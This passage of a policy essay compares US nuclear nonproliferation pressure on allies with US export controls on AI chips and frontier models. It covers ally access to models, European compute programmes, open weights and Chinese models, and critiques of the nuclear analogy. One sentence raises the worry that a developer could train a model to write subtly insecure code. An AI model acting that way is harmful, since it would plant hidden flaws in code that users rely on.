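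This episode is better evidence of inhibition than the June order because AISI is an ally's official tester, not a customer who might misuse the model, and it had worked with both companies before. Excluding it may also have left the United States knowing less about its own models, since Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. But Washington asked only to test the models first, and it soon reversed course. On 12 October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported that American developers could again give AISI early access. According to LBC, British lobbying had helped.

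The EU's experience suggests that the companies' own choices also affected access. ENISA received Astra within about a week of its release, but didn't get Mythos 5 until 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither side said which configuration of Mythos ENISA had. Both companies were subject to the same government, so American policy alone can't explain the difference.

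No public American order limits the use of Astra by nationality. For Mythos, control passed back and forth:

| 2026 | Access outside the United States | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | AISI and some British financial institutions get Mythos | Anthropic, with the White House resisting a wider release |
| 12–30 June | No one can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The US government, by order |
| July | Fable 5 returns for everyone, and foreign partners wait for Mythos 5 | Anthropic and the US government |
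| September | ENISA gets Mythos 5, but no foreign organisation has Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, possibly at the White House's request |

In the spring, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access to Mythos, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. The EU also had a legal means of getting access. A Commission spokesperson said that once the EU could enforce its AI Act against such models in August 2026, it would secure access if necessary, according to IAPP. The Commission has not said whether this threat led to the agreement. AISI has no such power and relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

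### What allies are building

The June order led politicians who agree on little else to call for Europe to have its own models. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists the French nationalist Jordan Bardella, the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders, and Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party. The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, raised the ban with the Trump administration. She told Bloomberg that Europe needed access to American models but also had to rely less on single companies and foreign countries, according to *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*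 (PYMNTS, 2026).

Allied governments had begun paying for computing power well before this. Their plans are large by the standards of public research but small beside American ones:

| Programme | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's sovereign computing strategy | December 2024 | C$2 billion |
| EU "gigafactories" | Announced February 2025 | €20 billion for four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each |
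| Isambard-AI, Britain | Fully open July 2025 | £225 million, about 5,400 chips |
| JUPITER, Germany | Opened September 2025 | About 24,000 chips |
| South Korea's order from Nvidia | October 2025 | Over 260,000 chips, of which about 50,000 are for the government |
| Stargate, United States (OpenAI and partners) | Announced January 2025 | Up to $500 billion over four years |

JUPITER has less than a tenth of the computing power of the largest data centre in operation in late 2025. A gigafactory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could match that data centre, since those chips would provide about as much TPP as 250,000 H200s. But the Commission had not opened the formal competition for sites by the end of 2025, and the largest American data centres will have grown by the time Europe finishes a gigafactory.

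There is a similar gap in private funding. Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known model developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machines. Anthropic raised $13 billion the same month. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released that December, on 3,000 H200 chips, about 1 per cent of what the largest data centre held.

Weak European demand for AI may be a problem too. PYMNTS cites a European Central Bank study in which 70 per cent of the euro-area firms surveyed used AI, but only 7 per cent used it intensively. The Decoder reports that Europe also lacks large data centres and enough power generation, and that European experts disagree about what to do.

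### Whether American restrictions caused these plans

Allies' national AI programmes were probably not simply a response to American restrictions. On 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, Britain published its plan to increase public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, so the plan can't have been a reaction to the rule. The EU had been setting up smaller "AI factories" around its public supercomputers since 2024. South Korea, Britain, France and Germany all funded national programmes even though they were in the Diffusion Rule's top group. As with France's Plan Calcul, worry about American companies came before many of the American restrictions.

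Industrial policy explains much of the allies' response. Governments want some of the jobs, profits and tax revenue from AI, and they have subsidised chip factories for the same reason. In 2025 South Korea set up a competition to build a national model, and the teams included Naver and SK Telecom, companies that could hope to sell it.

Privacy law gives European buyers another reason to prefer a local supplier. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable to investigate misuse, and admits that this has hurt it with customers. A French hospital might want to run a model on its own computers even if Washington had never restricted access to American ones.

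Doubts about the alliance are harder to separate from fear of being cut off. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The report made European officials worry about software in general, a year before anyone lost access to Fable.

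The June order gave supporters of European AI their first real example of this fear coming true. The same argument has spread to Britain, which has since regained the access it lost. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He also wants Britain to develop more of its own technology. So far the restrictions have had a more visible effect on the debate than on budgets, since all the programmes in the table predate June 2026.

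JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Mistral all use Nvidia chips, so Europe could replace American models and still need American permission to expand its data centres.

### Open weights as a way out

Once a company has downloaded the weights of an open-weight model, neither the developer nor Washington can cut off its access, though the company still needs chips to run the model. Mistral published the weights of Large 3, and Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus in September 2025.

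Many of the most capable open models are Chinese, however, so allies that use them instead of American models replace one foreign source with another. South Korea eliminated Naver from its competition in January 2026 partly because Naver's model used components from one of Alibaba's open models.

The supply of Chinese models also depends partly on American chips. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right, tighter chip controls could slow the release of models that allies use as a substitute. But DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips and aims to finish it in 2027.

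American officials and politicians have debated whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States. Singh dates the discussion to July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap with the best closed American models at a much lower price. Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of Chinese AI technology.

Supporters of a ban cite national security. For instance, a developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code, and a buyer might not notice. The common worry that China will collect users' data applies to Chinese apps but much less to downloaded weights, because a company can run them on its own computers without sending anything to China.

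Jensen Huang of Nvidia has opposed restrictions on open models, and his company signed open letters against them. Nvidia gains when more businesses run models from any country, because those businesses need chips. Smaller American companies also like the Chinese models because they are cheaper than the alternatives.

A ban would be hard to enforce because copies of the weights are already all over the internet. A source at a Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that Congress could instead make it illegal to download and deploy them. That would discourage large companies, which have lawyers and auditors, more than individuals.

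A ban of this kind would limit only what Americans use, so it would not be inhibition. It would come closer if Washington pressed allies to adopt it too, since they would lose an alternative to American models. Telecoms offer a precedent. In July 2020, after American pressure and new American limits on Huawei's chip supply, Britain ordered its mobile operators to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

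## What the nuclear and AI cases share and where they differ

Washington has restricted nuclear technology for eighty years and advanced AI for only four, so the AI half of any comparison may soon change. Side by side, the cases look like this:

| Restricted state | Main American motive | Tools | What the state received | Did the rival power help? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany (ally) | Control over nuclear war, unity of NATO | Treaty, threat to withdraw troops | Troops, a voice in NATO planning, changes to the treaty | Yes, Moscow | Bargaining, compliance |
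| South Korea, Taiwan (dependent on Washington) | Preventing a new bomb | Threats to loans, fuel and arms | Arms, reactors and, for Seoul, troops | No | Compliance, some later secret work |
| Pakistan (partner) | Preventing a bomb and its transfer | Sanctions, aid with limits attached | Aid and aircraft until 1990 | No, China sold it reactors | Building anyway |
| France (ally) | Avoiding help to a force outside NATO control | Refusal of computers and missile technology | Later, secret help with its weapons | No | Building anyway, substitution |
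| India (non-aligned) | Slowing a bomb programme | Bans on reactors and fuel, limits on computers | A weaker Cray, civilian trade from 2008 | Partly, Moscow joined the suppliers' group | Building anyway, substitution, other suppliers, charges of discrimination |
| Countries ranked in 1995 (mixed) | Slowing weapons programmes | Speed limits on computers | Steadily looser limits | No, Russia was a target | Linking slower machines |
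| China (rival) | Keeping a lead, denying military uses | Bans on chips and chipmaking machines | Older chips | China is the rival | Substitution, renting abroad, bargaining |
| Second group of 2025 (mostly partners) | Keeping the frontier in a few countries | Caps on chips | A larger allowance for security promises | No | Charges of discrimination, bargaining |
| Southeast Asia (partners) | Keeping computing from Chinese companies | Licences, threats to trade | Easier terms for American-owned sites | No | Mostly compliance |
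| Foreign users of frontier models (mostly allies) | Security, American first access | Order to suspend, request to withhold | Access restored | No | Lobbying, plans for their own models |

### Motives and targets

In both fields American officials have argued that the technology is dangerous in other hands and that the United States should stay ahead, but with AI they have put more weight on staying ahead. Kennedy wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany but did not want to hold back its industry. Chris McGuire worked on technology policy in Biden's White House when it wrote the 2022 chip controls. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast conversation with his colleague Sebastian Mallaby, he says officials expected computing power to decide how good AI became and expected AI to have military uses everywhere, from logistics to cyberattack. They also valued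 the economic benefits of being ahead. Some were certain that AI would keep improving with computing power and others, including McGuire, thought it a strong possibility, but they agreed that the controls were worth having either way.

Inhibition in Gavin's sense requires restrictions on friendly countries that competition with a rival does not explain. Only two AI cases come close. Biden's Diffusion Rule capped how much computing power Poland or India could own even if every chip was secure, and Trump's White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers until Americans had reviewed them. Washington dropped both policies within months. In Southeast Asia, it is trying to keep Chinese companies from gaining access to chips, and it worries much less about what Malaysia itself might do with them.

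The United States restricted nuclear cooperation even with allies from the start, ending its cooperation with Britain straight after the Second World War. It applied its AI restrictions to China first and later extended them to other countries.

### Tools and rewards

To slow the spread of nuclear weapons, Washington has used treaties, inspections, sanctions, loans, troops and, in Iran, bombing. For AI it has relied almost entirely on export licences. No AI treaty binds third countries, and Washington has not offered to defend any country in exchange for going without advanced AI.

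The United States can cut off an AI company's foreign customers within a day, a tool with no good nuclear counterpart. A power reactor runs for a year or more on a load of fuel, which gives its owner time to look for another supplier. When the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, the company's customers abroad lost Fable 5 the same day.

The rewards also differ. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty got promises of civilian technology and disarmament talks, and many also had a security guarantee. Countries facing AI restrictions have mostly received only partial access to the restricted technology, such as a larger chip allowance or an older chip. The Gulf states did better, but they had to promise large investments. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist whose paper appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear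 Risks* (2026), credits much of the treaty's success to its bargain. He thinks it will be hard to find AI terms that satisfy countries that have the technology, nearly have it or lack it.

### Why China has not played Moscow's part

Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2022 but now has doubts. He argues that Washington had to choose between countering powerful AI in China and countering powerful AI in the hands of terrorists and rogue states. In his view, withholding chips from China lost Washington the partner it needed against terrorists and rogue states.

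McGuire says Biden's officials considered and rejected a partnership with China. They thought managing AI jointly would be much riskier than having a large American lead, which they believed they could get. They also doubted Chinese good faith, because Beijing regards arms control as a tool Washington used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

The nuclear record gives each of them some support. Washington and Moscow restrained West Germany together while competing elsewhere, and Washington did not have to give Moscow any weapons technology to get its help. This fits McGuire's view that rivals can make such deals without supplying each other. But by 1966 the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal, so neither government was still trying to keep the other from having one. China is still short of chips, and the United States wants to keep it that way, so a similar deal would require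 Beijing to help enforce limits on other countries while Washington enforced limits on China.

The closer Cold War precedent for the controls on China itself is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the Soviet Union fell behind because its economy could not absorb or spread the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese companies are absorbing banned technology and building on it. CoCom also strained alliances. In the 1980s, Washington discovered that a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold Moscow equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. American frustration with such lapses led to controls that reached into allied countries and caused political crises there.

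### Six ways to resist

States have resisted American restrictions in six main ways, and most have combined several.

Building anyway means acquiring a forbidden technology despite the pressure, as Pakistan and India did with the bomb. The nearest AI parallel is China's development of strong models, although American law withheld chips from China and never forbade it to train a model. Chinese developers also have no threshold to cross that compares to India's 1974 nuclear test at Pokhran.

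Domestic substitution means making the withheld input at home. India did this with reactors and heavy water, and China is attempting it with chips and the machines that make them. *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Georgetown University researchers reviewed 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from 2020 and found none that specified a Chinese AI chip. Yet it also reports that Beijing was already firmly committed to producing competitors to American chips.

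Some states turned to other nuclear suppliers. South Korea and Pakistan ordered reprocessing plants from France, and India found other sources of fuel for Tarapur. No one outside the American-controlled supply chain sells comparable AI chips in large numbers, so Chinese companies rented the restricted chips abroad or bought them from smugglers. Models are much easier to replace, because a company that loses access to an American one can download a Chinese one.

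Charges of discrimination have had mixed results. India's complaint about "nuclear apartheid" never changed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of member. Governments that objected to their place in the Diffusion Rule had more success, since the Commerce Department cited the damage to relations with them when it abandoned the rule. But that rule wasn't backed by a treaty, and Nvidia was also lobbying against it.

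A country can bargain with Washington only if it has something Washington wants. West Germany could offer its signature on the Nonproliferation Treaty, and the Emirates could offer money and electricity. China could also harm the United States, and it made Washington suspend an export control by withholding rare earths.

States that depended heavily on the United States have usually complied, as Miller's work on sanctions would predict. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their reprocessing plans, and Southeast Asian governments have mostly accepted the November rule. But Taiwan resumed its secret work in the 1980s, and it is too early to know how strict Malaysia's enforcement will be.

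### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known policy proposal built on the nuclear precedent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and propose a strategy of deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation.

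Under the deterrence pillar, a great power that tried to dominate through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The nonproliferation pillar is meant to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors" such as terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, developers would protect model weights from theft, and technical safeguards would stop customers from misusing the models. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it implausible that developers could keep their secrets from a superpower.

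The nonproliferation pillar is very different from inhibition as Gavin describes it, and closer to the effort to keep plutonium from terrorists. The deterrence pillar even assumes that rival powers will have advanced AI. Sharing the benefits of AI with other countries comes up only in the paper's conclusion, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty made access to civilian technology part of the deal.

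*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the deterrence pillar. If data centres became hard to sabotage, rivals could only threaten to attack them with missiles, which would risk nuclear war. The nonproliferation pillar does not depend on such threats.

Hochberg and Gomez (2024) compare today's most advanced models to nuclear weapons in the 1950s and call for tougher controls on chip exports to China. Gomez runs a computing company, so he has a commercial interest in the field. The same comparison can also support working with China to deny dangerous models to others, as Mallaby argues.

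### What 43 studies do with the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examined how scholars use the comparison. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for works in English, and followed up their references. She kept those that were mainly about AI risks or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear record, examined a nuclear case or theory closely enough, and made recommendations.

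The remaining 43 fall into four groups. Some cover the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control nuclear technology. Others deal with strategy between great powers, international institutions and treaties, or domestic safety regulation.

Hatz finds that the analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ. It gives researchers a developed vocabulary for deterrence and stability, as well as warnings. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy. In one of the studies, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable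 to each other, and they doubt that AI is close to that point.

Hatz's selection rules make this conclusion more likely, because a scholar who thinks the analogy useless is unlikely to write a detailed study of a nuclear case. She does discuss the critics and notes that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from. But none of her four groups centres on American pressure on allies, the part of the nuclear record most relevant to the Diffusion Rule.

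### The case against

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the main argument against the analogy in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay in AI Frontiers. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can get only from them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this test, but Horowitz and Kahn think nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, China will in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Export controls can therefore delay the spread of the technology but cannot prevent it. They would rather govern AI through standards bodies and agencies like those that oversee medicines and aviation.

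Some of this applies to the bomb too. Uranium ore is fairly common, and any state that masters enrichment can make its own bomb material, as Pakistan did. Nuclear export controls also slowed weapons programs, and in many countries the delay was enough because the government changed its mind about building a bomb. Klyman and Piliero, who also think the differences outweigh the similarities, accept that governments can control access to the chips used for the most advanced models.

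The critics also point to five more specific differences.

### No clear line between civil and military use

Klyman and Piliero argue that AI does not have separate peaceful and harmful modes. A system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. An inspector can check whether a plant is enriching uranium to bomb grade, but a model has nothing similar to check.

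The best reply is that regulators can limit quantities without judging purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as a "significant quantity", enough that a state might make a bomb from it. American chip rules likewise use a chip's total processing performance. Panda objects that physics largely fixes the nuclear amounts, while no one can say how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because data, training methods and design matter too.

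Quantity limits can work as law, but for AI they are less precise and cause the restricted country greater losses. A state can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, while a state that accepts a cap on computing gives up some capacity for medical research and business along with any military use.

### Value that grows by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn write that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They allow that superintelligence might one day be an exception.

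The contrast between nuclear weapons, which a state either has or lacks, and AI, which improves gradually, is overstated. Gavin notes that a state can hold many nuclear positions short of a full arsenal, and AI abilities can arrive suddenly, as Mythos's skill at cyberattacks did.

Delay can still be useful even though AI's value builds gradually, but its length matters. Mallaby thinks a lead of three to six months matters little, because a country can make up the difference by putting AI to work faster. McGuire thinks a lead of 18 to 24 months would be too long to make up this way.

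AI's lack of a clear threshold causes more trouble for treaties. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, though some senior officials still did not want to believe it. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that anything comparable will reveal the first superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could use a nuclear explosion as its dividing line. An AI treaty would need a more arbitrary one, such as the Diffusion Rule's threshold for training, and aircraft could not detect when a developer crossed it.

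### Knowledge that copies freely

Panda points out that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew before their first atomic bomb test that keeping any single secret would not stop others from building a bomb. Nuclear controls therefore focused on nuclear material, and supporters of AI controls can likewise focus on chips.

Someone who copies a bomb design still has to build the bomb, while someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on computing but accept that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls. Running a model for millions of users still takes many chips, but a small group that wants to misuse one does not need to run it at that scale.

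McGuire describes another way AI capabilities can leak, called distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. By contrast, a country would not learn how to build a reactor by buying electricity from an American one.

Mallaby proposes that the United States and China agree to ban powerful open-weight models and supply AI to other countries only if they do the same. McGuire agrees that open models are a growing danger, but points out that an American ban could conflict with freedom of speech and that China publishes the best open models. Beijing would have to give up one of its main ways of winning foreign users, so copying remains the hardest of the five differences to address.

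### Private owners with a reason to sell

States monopolised the material used in nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies lead AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. These companies want customers, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to keep its customers in China.

Nuclear exporters wanted customers too, and France and West Germany sold reprocessing technology over American objections. In some ways a private company is easier to control than a foreign government. Washington can fine Nvidia but could not fine France, and because one American company designs most of the leading chips, officials have fewer sellers to watch. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would rely on this.

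Private ownership does more damage to controls through politics. No American company made its money by selling nuclear bombs, but Nvidia earns billions from chips and has argued against several controls. The government also has a small reason to approve more sales because it gets a share of the H200 revenue. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and not only because of smuggling.

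### Limits that age

A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago, but the United States had to keep raising its speed limits on computer exports as ordinary machines overtook them.

Officials can write limits that rise automatically, as Biden's control on model weights would have done. They can also control something that changes more slowly, such as chipmaking equipment. McGuire calls this equipment the foundation of the policy, since five companies make the vast majority of the advanced machines. Nuclear controls have also aged, because centrifuge plants are smaller and easier to hide than the enrichment plants of the 1940s.

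Better algorithms, however, keep reducing the computing needed for any given ability. McGuire worries that a small open model on someone's own computer could eventually do what now alarms officials. A rising limit suits a government that wants to stay ahead, because it always covers the newest technology, but it does little for one that fears a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, because the computing needed for that ability eventually falls below the limit.

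### Whether anything in AI works like a security guarantee

An AI equivalent of a security guarantee would have to reduce a country's need for its own advanced AI, and countries want AI for economic reasons as well as military ones.

Existing alliances meet part of the military need. NATO has said that a serious cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defence, whatever tools the attacker used. Early access to models such as Mythos also helps a country's banks and agencies defend themselves, but the United States has made no binding promise of access and interrupted it in 2026.

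Of the current proposals, those that promise supply come closest to meeting the economic need. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe in which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and withhold essential inputs from states outside the arrangement. Mallaby's bargain also relies on supply. Both resemble Atoms for Peace more than NATO because they offer a country the technology on conditions, but no protection from others who have it.

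Allies have long doubted nuclear guarantees too. Global Security Review asks whether an American president would risk losing Los Angeles to defend Seoul. American troops in South Korea make the promise more believable, since an attack would probably kill some of them. American-owned data centres abroad might make a promise of AI access slightly more believable, because their owners would lose money if Washington cut off the host country. But those owners must also obey American law, and they could switch off the service if ordered to.

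Any such bargain would also require persuading far more governments, because almost every government wants advanced AI. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that few states have nuclear weapons mainly because the vast majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against them. Coe and Vaynman's account of the treaty likewise depends on most states being willing to forgo nuclear weapons.

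A state asked to go without its own frontier AI therefore has good reason to keep a way out of the arrangement. It can maintain some computing of its own, store open models that it can run without permission, and buy from more than one country. Japan similarly kept its enrichment plant while under American protection. The state can also ask for written terms, as West Germany did before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These might include notice before any cut-off, the right to keep running a model that its hospitals depend on, and a date when the limits expire. Washington would probably resist the first two, because they would weaken its power to cut off access immediately.
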